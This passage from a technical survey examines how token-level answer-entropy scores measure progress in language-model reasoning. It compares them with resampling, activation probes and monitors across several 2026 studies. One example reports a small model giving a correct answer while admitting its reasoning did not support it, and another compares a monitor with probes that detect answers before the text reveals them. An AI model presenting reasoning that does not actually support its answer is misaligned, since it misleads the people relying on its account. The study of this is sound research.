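$$O\!\left(\frac{K^3 L d}{C} + \frac{K^2 L^2 d}{2C} + L^2 d\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of chunks, and conclude that chunking reduces the overhead per token by a factor of $C$.

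The formula can't be right under either reading of $C$. If $C$ is the number of chunks, the formula is smallest when every token has its own chunk, which means no batching. If $C$ is the number of tokens in a chunk, the formula implies that one enormous batch would eliminate nearly all the arithmetic, even though 2,001 postfixes require the same multiplications however they are grouped.

Batching reduces the number of calls to the model. With 64 postfixes per batch, 2,001 probes take 32 calls. Each call reads the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for an input of four tokens. Batching can therefore save a lot of time, but larger batches stop helping once the processor is fully occupied. Batching also works only on finished text, because a program that monitors a model as it writes has to run each probe when the text arrives.

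Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured what live probing costs in practice. On AIME 2025, a model took 504 seconds and 14,556 tokens without probing. A stopping rule based on answer entropy used 19% fewer tokens and 17% less time, so the probes used up little of the saving. Dynasor, which stops when successive forced answers agree, used 12% fewer tokens but only 2% less time. (The text names a 4-billion-parameter model, but the accuracies and token counts match those it gives elsewhere for a 7-billion-parameter one.)

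### A worked example

One problem in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she makes per day, and the answer is $18.

He et al. show solutions to this problem from models trained with five methods. The solution from their own method takes 24 words. A solution from DAPO, a comparison method, takes 80, and the first 27 only restate the question. The trace below follows the longer solution. Its entropies are invented and are for the whole answer rather than its first token.

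| Reasoning so far ends with | Answer entropy (bits) | Drop (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.20 | |
| the eggs laid, eaten and baked | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| the subtraction, "16 − 7" | 2.90 | 0.30 |
| "9 eggs" | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| "9 × 2 =" | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| "18" | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The drops add up to $0.00 + 0.30 + 1.80 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 3.15$ bits, which is the difference between the first entropy and the last.

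At the start, the model is about as uncertain as if it had nine equally likely answers. Restating the question doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the model has already read it. More than half of the total reduction comes with "9 eggs", the result of the only step that takes some working out. The token "18" scores only 0.25 bits, even though it is the answer, because a model that has written "9 × 2 =" will nearly always give 18 if forced to answer at that point.

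Each row covers several tokens, so a drop of 0 doesn't mean that every token in the row scored 0. The 27 words that restate the question could have positive and negative scores that cancel. If the model had miscounted and written "10 eggs" and then "20", all six entropies could still have been the same.

### Noise and negative scores

Real entropies rarely fall as smoothly as in this example. Measuring first-token entropy involves no random sampling, so repeated measurements match except for small rounding differences. But the entropy can rise or fall slightly with each new word for reasons that have little to do with progress on the problem, such as whether the reasoning is cut off mid-phrase.

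Setting negative scores to zero, on the grounds that mutual information is never negative, can make the total depend so strongly on how often one probes that it is very little use for measuring the reasoning. Suppose the answer entropy alternates between 1.0 and 1.1 bits for 1,000 tokens. The scores alternate between −0.1 and 0.1, and the net drop is 0. With the negative scores set to zero, the remaining 500 scores of 0.1 add up to 50 bits, although the model's uncertainty never exceeded 1.1 bits. Probing only every second token would give a total of 0.

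The same thing happens with less regular noise. Suppose each entropy estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the true entropy is constant, setting negative scores to zero adds an average of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ bits per token. With $\sigma = 0.05$ bits, this comes to about 56 bits over 2,000 tokens.

Adding up the signed scores in a sentence cancels this noise, just as it cancels errors from cutting mid-sentence, leaving only the errors in the entropies at the sentence's start and end. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07 bits for both a single token's score and the total of a 30-token sentence. If the sentence reduces the true entropy by 0.3 bits, its tokens average 0.01 bits each, well below the noise, but the total is about four times the noise.

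Wang and colleagues' entropy curves had many small bumps when they measured after every line. In one chain, they also tried longer units, ending each one at a line they had marked by hand as stating an answer, and the entropy at those lines fell much more steadily. This is only one chain, and entropy is likely to be unusually low just after the model states an answer, so choosing those lines may have made the curve smoother than measuring at the ends of other steps would.

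Individual scores can also mislead when the entropy dips briefly. If it goes from 1.0 bits to 0.2 and then back to 1.0 over two tokens, the tokens score 0.8 and −0.8. A list of the highest-scoring tokens would include the first without showing that the second undid its effect. Xu and colleagues found that such dips during the uncertain part of a chain can trigger rules that stop at the first low value, so their own rule accumulates evidence over several measurements.

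In training, He and colleagues keep negative scores but rescale every score by subtracting the completion's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A negative value then means only that a token scored below average. This avoids the false total of 50 bits, but it doesn't remove noise. In the alternating example, the scores of −0.1 and 0.1 become −1 and 1, as they would if the entropy had changed by a whole bit at each token. The rescaled scores also add up to 0 in every completion, so they no longer measure how much uncertainty the reasoning removed.

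### Repeating with other postfixes

Repeating a probe gives the same entropy, so testing how far a score can be trusted means changing the postfix. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) probed 46,360 prefixes from two reasoning models working on competition mathematics, each with two differently worded postfixes asking for an answer. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third.

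Over all prefixes, the two wordings' accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points, so neither was simply a bad postfix. Some disagreement is expected when a model's top two answers are nearly tied, and these comparisons use single answers, not entropies. Still, they are a good reason to be more sceptical of scores near the start of a chain.

Averaging over neighbouring prefixes is no substitute for a second postfix. Mo and colleagues point out that successive probes use almost the same text, so when one is wrong, the next is likely to be wrong in the same way.

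A reasonable procedure is to compute each sentence's drop in uncertainty with three postfixes and report the average and the range. If 2,000 tokens form 80 sentences, three four-token postfixes at 81 prefixes take 972 positions, about an eighth as many as probing after every token with one postfix.

The postfixes should differ in wording or format but request the same thing. *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses two that make different requests. One asks the model to summarize and give its answer, while the other first states that the previous reasoning was incorrect. On olympiad problems, the two answers increasingly agreed in chains that ended correctly but continued to differ in chains that ended incorrectly. Such a pair is useful for testing whether a hint of error can change the model's answer, but averaging token scores across the two postfixes would mix the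 model's uncertainty with its response to the hint.

### How often to probe

When Wang and colleagues probed every 50, 100 or 200 tokens, the entropy curves kept their shape but became smoother as the interval grew. They couldn't test whether the longer intervals would change the accuracy of early stopping, because they measured accuracy only at paragraph breaks.

Probing at longer intervals smooths the curve by hiding what happens between probes. The individual measurements are no more precise. For the same chain and postfix, probing every 200 tokens gives exactly the same values as probing every 100, with every other point missing, so the total drop between any two points that both curves include is also the same. If the entropy falls from 1.0 bits to 0.2 and rises to 0.9 between two probes 200 tokens apart, the longer interval shows only a drop of 0.1 bits.

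The best probing interval depends on the purpose. Probing at the end of each sentence is enough to find the sentence that settled an answer. For deciding when a model can stop, probing every 50 or 100 tokens is enough, since stopping that many tokens late wastes little computation.

One can also combine long and short probing intervals. For 2,000 tokens, probing every 100 takes 21 probes. Probing after each token in the three intervals with the largest changes takes another 297, for a total of 318 instead of 2,001. This misses any interval in which a large rise and a large fall cancel out, so it is worth also checking a few intervals that show little net change.

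The interval between probes matters more when each probe generates an answer instead of reading one token's probabilities. Mo and colleagues probed every 64 tokens and allowed up to 32 tokens for each answer, so probing could add half as many tokens as the reasoning itself. Counting these tokens reduced the measured savings from the stopping rules they tested by 4 to 7 percentage points.

### Scoring with a smaller model

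All of this requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Even with access, adding probes to a very large model that runs across many machines can be difficult. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the reasoning text to a smaller "proxy" model and computing the entropy from the proxy's probabilities.

The proxy has to process the reasoning itself, because it can't use another model's cache, but this still takes little compute. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy to decide when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model should stop. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of positions, such a proxy could score every token of a 2,000-token chain with about 11% of the compute of a single pass of the large model over the same text.

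Wang and colleagues also used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a proxy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose probabilities aren't public. The proxy caused no delay because Claude's text arrived in chunks of about 100 tokens, and it could compute each entropy well before the next chunk arrived. In a test on eight AIME 2025 problems, the proxy stopped Claude at least a minute early on all but one of those Claude could solve. The sample is small because testing the answers along the way cost $20 to $30 per problem. The approach requires the full text of the reasoning, and they knew of no other closed model whose API provided it.

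A proxy's entropies measure the proxy's own uncertainty, which can be very different from that of the model that wrote the reasoning. Suppose a large model can work out 17 × 24 immediately, so its answer entropy is 0.1 bits before it writes anything. A small proxy might start at 3 bits and fall to 0.2 only after reading "340 + 68". The proxy would then assign 2.8 bits to a calculation that the large model didn't need. If the large model skips steps that the proxy can't fill in, the large model's answer may also be settled long before the proxy's entropy falls.

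Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the two models' entropies often level off at about the same time. That is enough for a stopping rule, but it doesn't show that both models would give the same tokens high scores. One could test this by scoring the same chains with two open models and comparing the results sentence by sentence. Comparing individual tokens is harder because the models may split the text differently. If the writer treats "340" as one token and the proxy splits it into three digits, one has to add the proxy's three scores before comparing them with the writer's.

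The link to mutual information depends on the coherence condition, which is also less likely to hold with a proxy because the forced answers come from one model and the next token from another. Proxy scores are better understood as measuring how much a piece of text helps the particular model reading it. They may be suitable for judging whether the written reasoning is useful to others, but they don't directly measure how much the text helped the model that wrote it.

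## When answers settle during reasoning

Reasoning models often reach their final answer well before they stop writing, though how early depends heavily on the question. Models often pick a multiple-choice option before any reasoning and keep it, whereas numeric answers usually change along the way. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they use different questions, lengths of reasoning and ways of averaging curves.

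### Accuracy and entropy

When Wang and colleagues made a model answer 128 times after every line of reasoning, the answers to a typical question went through three phases. At first almost none were correct. Then some were correct, seemingly by luck. Finally nearly all 128 agreed on the correct answer. First-token entropy started high, fell, and levelled off at about the same point as accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tried the entropy of the next reasoning token after a line break, which takes the same amount of compute. That curve was noisier and had no clear relation to accuracy. They suspect that it reflects whether the model is in the middle of a step or about to start a revision.

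Entropy and accuracy don't mathematically have to level off together, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know which part of training makes a model's confidence such a good sign of correctness. Entropy also tracked accuracy less closely on hard questions. On some questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science set, accuracy started fairly high and declined as the model reasoned. Entropy then either never levelled off or did so only after accuracy had peaked.

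With tool calls, by contrast, the model could write the correct call very early in its reasoning for most questions. Most of the remaining errors were in formatting, such as a date without quotation marks. Further reasoning sometimes fixed these errors and sometimes made them worse.

### How often the answer changes

A simpler measurement is to record only the top forced answer after each sentence and note when it last changes. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average.

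These averages combine four very different tasks: answering four-option questions, solving mathematics problems with numeric answers, writing a search query, and choosing a software tool. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. In the smoothed columns, a new answer counts only after it has held for several sentences in a row.

| Task | Chains whose answer changed | Smoothed | Changes per chain | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
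|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 3.6 | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 80.6% | 76.5% | 7.2 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 0.9 | 107 |
| Tool selection | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.2 | 856 |

Many changes are brief. In multiple-choice and numeric chains, the answer changed and then returned within three sentences two or three times per chain.

Both headline figures seem to come from smoothed data. Weighting each task by its number of chains gives 31% with smoothing and 37% without. The 760 tokens match the unweighted average of the last column, which is 756. That average gives tool selection a quarter of the weight, although only about 12 of its 1,000 chains contained a lasting change. It also seems to leave out chains whose answer never changed, in which all of the reasoning came after the model had picked its answer.

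The 32% is therefore a poor guide to any one kind of question. When Qwen3-4B was stopped almost as soon as it began reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 60 on the numeric ones. Even the numeric result may overstate how early answers settle, because the study kept only questions with single-token answers. If Qwen3 splits numbers into digits, as Qwen2.5 does, the only numeric answers left are single digits, which are much easier to guess than 18,250.

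Counting changes also misses any reasoning that only makes the model surer of the answer it already has.

### Gradual decline or sudden drop

Guo studied solutions by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems in seven subjects. Guo ran each solution through a separate model, Qwen3-8B, and measured that model's entropy along the correct answer after every step. In correct solutions, the entropy fell steadily. In wrong solutions, it stayed flat or rose in the subjects where the models did worst. In easier subjects, it sometimes fell but stayed higher than in correct solutions.

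Part of this contrast may come from the readout. Teacher forcing can make a reader look uncertain when it is confident of a wrong answer, so Guo's flat curves may include cases where the reader had settled on one.

Guo also found that the log loss on the correct answer didn't separate correct solutions from wrong ones, and was often lower for the wrong ones. This is hard to explain, because a solution that leads to the correct answer should make that answer more probable than a solution that leads to a different one. Guo's formula puts the answer directly after the reasoning, without a postfix, so the model's uncertainty about formatting may have hidden the difference.

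Using a separate model to read the reasoning may be a smaller problem. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) passed finished reasoning about addition problems between three training checkpoints of one model. Accuracy depended on which checkpoint wrote the reasoning and hardly at all on which one read it. But these checkpoints are much more alike than GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B.

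*Think or Not?* measured QwQ-32B's entropy over candidate answers after each paragraph of the model's own reasoning. Entropy again fell along chains that ended correctly, and later paragraphs reduced it less than earlier ones. *Think or Not?* reports that this slowdown was especially marked for incorrect answers.

Some decline is inevitable. A four-option question starts with at most 2 bits of entropy, so 50 paragraphs can remove at most 0.04 bits each on average, and once the entropy is near 0 there is nothing left to remove. It is more informative to look at when the entropy falls, which varied by task:

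- On CommonsenseQA, it fell quickly at the start. The model even ended up more confident when it skipped its usual long reasoning.
- On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and MuSR, which asks questions about long stories, the curves for correct and incorrect answers separated smoothly.
- On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, entropy rose before it fell. The researchers suggest that the early steps made the model less overconfident.

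QwQ-32B had lower entropy before any reasoning on questions it went on to answer correctly, most clearly on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. Comparing correct chains with incorrect ones therefore partly compares easy questions with hard ones, and this probably applies to Guo's results too.

Smooth average curves can also hide sudden drops. Suppose ten chains each fall from 2 bits to 0 in a single step, one at step 1, another at step 2 and so on. Their average falls by 0.2 bits at every step. Guo stretched or compressed solutions to a common number of steps before averaging them. He found that entropy fell gradually along the models' solutions, but dropped early and then levelled off along human ones. The gradual fall could still come from model solutions that each have one sudden drop, if the drops occur at different places.

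Xu and colleagues avoided this by lining up the curves at their sharpest drop before averaging. They measured the average entropy per token of the model's forced answers on 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic. The averaged curve dropped abruptly from an uncertain region, where accuracy was below 20%, to a confident region, where it was above 60%.

Lining up curves this way exaggerates the drop, because even random noise has a largest drop somewhere. But noise around a constant level would produce only a brief peak and then a brief dip, with the same level before and after, rather than two different lasting levels. The jump in accuracy is better evidence because Xu and colleagues didn't use accuracy to line up the curves.

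Evidence from individual chains supports this. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and tracked the model's confidence in it. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. Across 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Every chain has a commitment boundary by definition, so its position is meaningful only because the rise there is usually much larger than any other.

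They kept only chains in which reasoning had helped, dropping those where the model was correct without reasoning and those where confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. This removes most of the cases that make answers look settled from the start in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. Both studies can therefore be right. Many chains never change the answer, and those that improve it often do so mainly in one sentence.

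The position of the drop varied widely. Xu and colleagues found it 30–34% of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and 52–56% of the way through on hard ones. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the task. Across four sets of questions, the boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Xu and colleagues were unlikely to see such a difference between families, because all three of their models were Qwen models or built on one.

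A model can settle at a low percentage without solving the problem quickly, because the percentage also depends on how much it writes after finding the answer. If two models each need 600 tokens to find the answer, one that writes 400 more settles at 60%, while one that writes 2,400 tokens of checks settles at 20%. Xu and colleagues base their conclusion that stronger models converge earlier on gaps of about four percentage points between their strongest and weakest models. Longer checking after finding the answer could produce gaps of that size.

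Chains that settled earlier were also more often correct. The correlation between how late a chain settled and whether it was correct ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, depending on the model. Answers to hard problems settle later and are more often wrong, so this doesn't show that settling early helps.

### Short solutions to word problems

An experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* seems to contradict this. Two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each solved 200 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Each solution was cut off after every step, and the model was asked for its answer at each cut. In a variant with 100 problems, the model read a known correct solution instead of writing its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

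| Reasoning available | 3B, own solution | 7B, own solution | Correct solution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 step | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 14 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 steps | 27 | 14 | 53 |
| 4 steps | 24 | 16 | 77 |
| All | 56 | 49 | 99 |

Each model eventually got roughly 100 questions right, but it had the correct answer after one step on only about four of them. The larger model did worse than the smaller one, which is surprising on problems this easy and may mean that the scoring missed some correct answers. Supplied GSM8K solutions typically end with a line that states the answer, so part of the final rise from 77% to 99% may come from copying that answer.

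Still, the basic result is believable, and the type of question explains much of the conflict with the other studies. These questions have open-ended numeric answers, which the models almost never guessed without reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Qwen3-4B also changed its answer in about 80% of chains on numeric questions, and the early settling comes mostly from the other tasks.

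A point early in a long chain can come after several times as much text as an entire short solution contains. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 10,000 tokens in their main experiments, and 10–20% of that is 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. An ordinary model usually needs at most a few hundred tokens for a full GSM8K solution.

Training probably adds to the difference. A reasoning model often goes back to check its answer, whereas a general-purpose model tends to stop soon after finding one and so produces little text after the answer has settled.

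The studies also use different criteria for counting an early answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* counts one only if it is correct, while *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* counts any that matches the model's later answer, even if both are wrong.

None of these studies varies one factor at a time, so they don't show how much each factor contributes. Running Qwen3-4B and a Qwen2.5 model on the same GSM8K problems with the same postfix would at least separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

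### What a flat stretch can mean

When answer entropy stays about the same over many sentences, the token scores in those sentences add up to roughly 0. The answer may have settled, the model may be stuck, or it may be doing useful work that doesn't yet show in a forced answer, so a total near 0 doesn't prove that the tokens were wasted.

**The answer is settled.** Here the entropy is low and the top answer stays the same, but it may still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports 5.2% accuracy, yet the forced answer never changed in 39.2% of chains. Even if every correct answer came from those chains, at least 34% of all chains kept the same wrong answer throughout.

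*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option ranked first by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed first until the end. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment by the model's final answer, so that a model can be committed to a wrong answer.

One can only be sure in hindsight that an answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues found many chains in which gpt-oss-20b gave an intermediate answer with fairly high confidence (0.69 on average) and later changed it. Different chains for the same question tended to produce the same intermediate answers. Some of these may be numbers that any solution has to calculate, which the model can mistakenly give when forced to answer early.

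**The model is stuck.** The entropy stays high no matter what the model writes. On GPQA-Diamond questions that the model never solved, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed low throughout and entropy never stabilized. Some of the chains that Xu and colleagues studied also never left the uncertain region. A stuck model's entropy may rise and fall with no downward trend rather than stay flat, so the pattern is easier to recognize over a long stretch than over a few sentences.

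**Useful steps can leave entropy unchanged.** Suppose a question asks for the sum of three amounts, each of which takes a line to calculate. After two lines, a model forced to answer still has to guess the third amount. If eight values seem equally likely, its answer entropy is 3 bits. The entropy might also have been 3 bits at the start, if the model had eight equally likely rough guesses at the total. The third line then reduces the entropy to 0 and gets all the credit, although the answer depends on all three lines. The same thing happens in the parity example, where every bit but the last scores 0.

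The first step in the GSM8K experiment may be an example of this, since it barely raised accuracy but later steps presumably built on it. But accuracy is a cruder measure than entropy. If a step narrows 100 equally likely answers to 20, it removes 2.3 bits of uncertainty but raises the chance of a correct answer only from 1% to 5%. So the entropy curve may not have been flat during that first step.

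Together, the entropy level and the top answer are usually enough to distinguish a settled answer from the other two cases. Both are needed because a complete reversal can leave the entropy unchanged.

Distinguishing a stuck model from one doing groundwork is harder, because both can produce the same high entropy throughout the stretch. A later drop in entropy suggests groundwork but doesn't prove it, since the model may have started over with a different method. A better test is to have the model finish its reasoning many times from the beginning of the stretch and many times from the end, allowing the same number of further tokens each time. If it succeeds more often from the end, the stretch contained useful work, even if every token in it scored 0.

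## Testing the scores against other measurements

A high token score means that a model's forced answers became less spread out when it wrote that token. Checking whether the token mattered to the solution requires an independent measurement, and He et al. offer mainly a visual check. Other researchers have measured the importance of tokens and sentences in quite different ways. Compared with those measurements, token scores seem to give more weight to the places where a model works out or writes down a result than to the places where it picks the right approach.

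### Heatmaps from a small model

He and colleagues plotted 26 heatmaps of solutions that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, wrote to GSM8K word problems. Each token's colour shows its score. They report that key numbers and connectives such as "since" and "proceed" score high, while restatements of the question and comments about the solution score low.

This is the expected pattern, but it is weak evidence. A rule that coloured every number and connective and left other tokens blank would produce a similar picture without any forced answers. The score is worth computing only if it does better than that rule, for example by separating a number the solution needs from an irrelevant one in the same question. He and colleagues include no such baseline in their discussion of the heatmaps. Their discussion also leaves some room for reading the expected pattern into the colours.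 They give "proceed" as one of two examples of an informative connective, but in a phrase like "let's proceed" it is a comment about the solution, and such comments are supposed to score low.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) gives a reason to compare tokens with others of the same type. It looks for words whose probability differs between correct and incorrect solutions, but uninformative tokens such as "$" and "=" also appeared to distinguish the two. The paper attributes this to biases in particular problems, so it counts only tokens that open a new paragraph. Token scores could have the same problem on GSM8K, where many answers are sums of money and "$" often comes just before a result.

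A deletion test would be more convincing than a heatmap. One would remove the high-scoring tokens, let the model finish, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of randomly chosen tokens of the same types.

He and colleagues describe the high-scoring tokens as informative for producing correct answers, but their formula never uses the correct answer. Before they trained it, the model solved only 43% of GSM8K test questions with 16 attempts at each. Many of its solutions therefore end in a wrong answer, and a high score in one of these may mark a token that made the model more certain of that wrong answer.

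The alternatives to forced answers each address a slightly different question:

| Measurement | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | How sure is the model of the answer it would give now? | the model's output probabilities |
| Resampling | What answer will the model eventually reach? | many full continuations per prefix |
| Activation probe | Can a small classifier already tell what the model will answer? | internal activations and training examples |
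| Trained predictor | Does the text help a trained reader predict the correct answer? | training questions with known answers |
| Hidden-state dependence | Is the model's internal state statistically related to the correct answer? | internal activations and known answers |

### Resampling the rest of the reasoning

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how likely a model is to succeed from a given point in its reasoning. They call this the potential of a prefix:

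$$\text{pot}_t = P(\text{final answer is correct} \mid \text{question and first } t \text{ reasoning tokens}).$$

To estimate it, they cut the reasoning after $t$ tokens, sample 128 continuations that each run until the model finishes on its own, and count how many give the correct answer.

They applied this to AIME 2024 competition problems, using only solutions that reached the correct answer and questions the model did not always solve. The table gives the percentage of solutions with each feature. An insight is a very sharp rise in potential within a few tokens, and a tangent is a very sharp fall. In a late spike, the potential stays near zero until close to the end.

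| Model | Insight | Late spike | Tangent | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 14 | 9.5 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 6 | 33 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37 | 5 | 40 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55 | 10 | 41 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 0 | 18 | 36 |

In Bachmann and colleagues' table, fewer than half of each model's solutions are monotone, and for three models the share is about one in six. In the text, however, they write that only half of the solutions are monotone.

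They also prove that the potential rises on average along correct solutions. The falls are compatible with this result because it concerns an average, although they regard the falls as going against it. The result follows from the coherence condition, which forecasts of the final answer always satisfy. A fraction $\text{pot}_t$ of the continuations from a prefix with potential $\text{pot}_t$ end correctly, so keeping only correct solutions weights each prefix by its own potential. The average potential then becomes $\mathbb{E}[\text{pot}_t^2]/\text{pot}_0$, which cannot decrease because the mean square of a martingale cannot decrease.

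The rise therefore results partly from selecting correct solutions, and it appears even if the model is guessing. If a model picks one of two answers at random, the potential in every correct solution jumps from 0.5 to 1 at the guess. Bachmann and colleagues found that most late spikes were guesses of this kind. In one solution, Qwen3-0.6B generated a long tangent, then the correct answer along with an acknowledgment that its reasoning didn't support it.

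The insights are easier to interpret. In a solution by Qwen2.5-7B, the potential fell during a tangent, then rose when the model identified the problem's symmetry in $x$ and $y$ and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. It also rose during a calculation that looks routine. On another problem, the potential rose only slightly while Qwen2.5-1.5B worked through what seemed the hardest part. Most of the rise came when the model used one variable to find another and added the two. The potential reflects what is difficult for the model, which people can misjudge from the text.

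Resampling requires far more computation than forcing answers. Resampling a 2,000-token chain 128 times from every prefix would take about 256 million generated tokens, if continuations are as long as the text they replace. Forced answers with a short postfix require about 10,000 token positions. Resampling estimates are also noisy. Even with 128 continuations per prefix, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points when the chance of success is near 50%.

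*Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for tokens that sharply reduce the chance of success. To handle the noise, it resamples from every position and keeps only drops that pass a one-sided significance test at the 95% level. This is better than a fixed threshold, but such a test would still flag about 100 tokens by chance in a 2,000-token chain whose true chance of success stayed at 50% throughout.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, uses a search that takes less computation to find what it calls pivotal tokens. The search estimates the chance of success at both ends of a passage. If the two estimates differ enough, it splits the passage and repeats the comparison on the parts until it reaches single tokens. The search is certain to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success is nearly monotone, and Bachmann and colleagues' results suggest that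 this is often false. If a passage contains both a tangent and the recovery from it, the chance of success is similar at both ends, so the search misses the tangent and the recovery.

Token probabilities can't replace resampling as a way to find the tokens that change a model's answer. Bigelow and colleagues checked whether the tokens at which the eventual answer shifted were just unlikely ones. They found only a very slight positive correlation between a token's probability and shifts in the answer. Many of the most important tokens were ones the model was nearly certain to write.

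*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) also uses resampling, but on whole sentences. Bachmann and colleagues say it focuses more on general moves, such as backtracking and self-checking, than on insights specific to a problem.

### The right approach and the settled answer

Resampling and forced answers disagree most importantly about tokens that start a good approach. Suppose a model begins an algebra problem by factoring an expression half of the time and expanding it the other half. It gets the problem right 90% of the time if it factors and 20% if it expands, so its overall chance of being right is 55%. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

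| Reasoning so far ends with | Chance of eventual success | Answer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.55 | 3.00 |
| "Factor" | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| the resulting multiplication | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| a statement of the answer | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Writing "Factor" raises the chance of success by 35 percentage points but scores 0, because a model that had to answer immediately afterward would still have about eight equally plausible guesses. The multiplication accounts for 2.6 of the 2.95 bits but hardly changes the chance of success, because the model can do it reliably.

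Both measurements are valid, but they suit different purposes. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a long multiplication may leave the potential unchanged even though the model has to carry it out. Shortening a finished chain requires knowing about the multiplication, which token scores are better at finding, whereas training a model to choose good approaches requires knowing about "Factor".

This matters for *IAPO*, a training method that bases part of each token's credit on its score. If answer entropy falls over a whole completion, the average score is positive, so "Factor", with a score of 0, would get less of that credit than the average token, even though it did the most to make the solution succeed.

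Resampling is also closer to the quantity that He and colleagues set out to estimate, the conditional mutual information between a token and the final answer. In the example, the choice between factoring and expanding carries

$$H(0.55) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.9) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.2) = 0.397 \text{ bits}$$

about whether the final answer will be correct, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. If the forced answers stay equally uncertain after either choice, the average token score at that position is 0.

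### How often forced and free answers agree

The distinction matters when a forced answer often differs from the answer that the model reaches on its own. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a study from July 2026, compared the two on questions about future events, using a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model. The model's forced answer before any reasoning matched its most common answer across ten runs of free reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of questions from a different source.

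The 67% figure would be easier to interpret if we knew how often one free run matches the most common free answer. If that rate were only 75%, 67% would be close to the best that any single answer could achieve. At 95%, reasoning would be changing many answers that were otherwise stable.

Changing an answer rarely improved it. Among questions where the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer in only 4% and to the same wrong answer in 72%. In the remaining 24%, the model apparently moved from one wrong answer to another, so token scores could be large even though the answer was still wrong. Free reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set.

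Forecasting is close to a best case for agreement, because the model either has relevant evidence in its prompt or doesn't, and there is little to calculate. On GSM8K, the two Qwen2.5 models in *The Last Word Often Wins* almost never had the correct answer before reasoning, so the forced answer at the start must have differed from the final one on nearly every problem they solved. The 67% therefore shouldn't be applied to mathematics, where He and colleagues did most of their training.

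Forced answers could be read reliably in the forecasting study. The probabilities computed from the model's output almost exactly matched how often each answer appeared when forced answers were sampled, with a correlation of 0.982. The remaining differences between forced and free answers therefore come almost entirely from the reasoning and from random variation between free runs.

### Predicting the answer from activations or text

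A classifier trained on a model's internal activations can forecast the model's final answer with less compute than resampling. Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probes on prefixes of random length, with the model's own final answer as the target. Given the reasoning so far, an ideal probe of this kind would give the same probability for each final answer as resampling. It needs only one pass over the text, but it has to be trained first, and the answers have to come from a fixed list such as the options A to D.

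They compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning and named the option the reasoning had reached, if any. For each pair of methods, they measured the difference in how fast accuracy grew during the reasoning. A value near 0 means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model became able to give it.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
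|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

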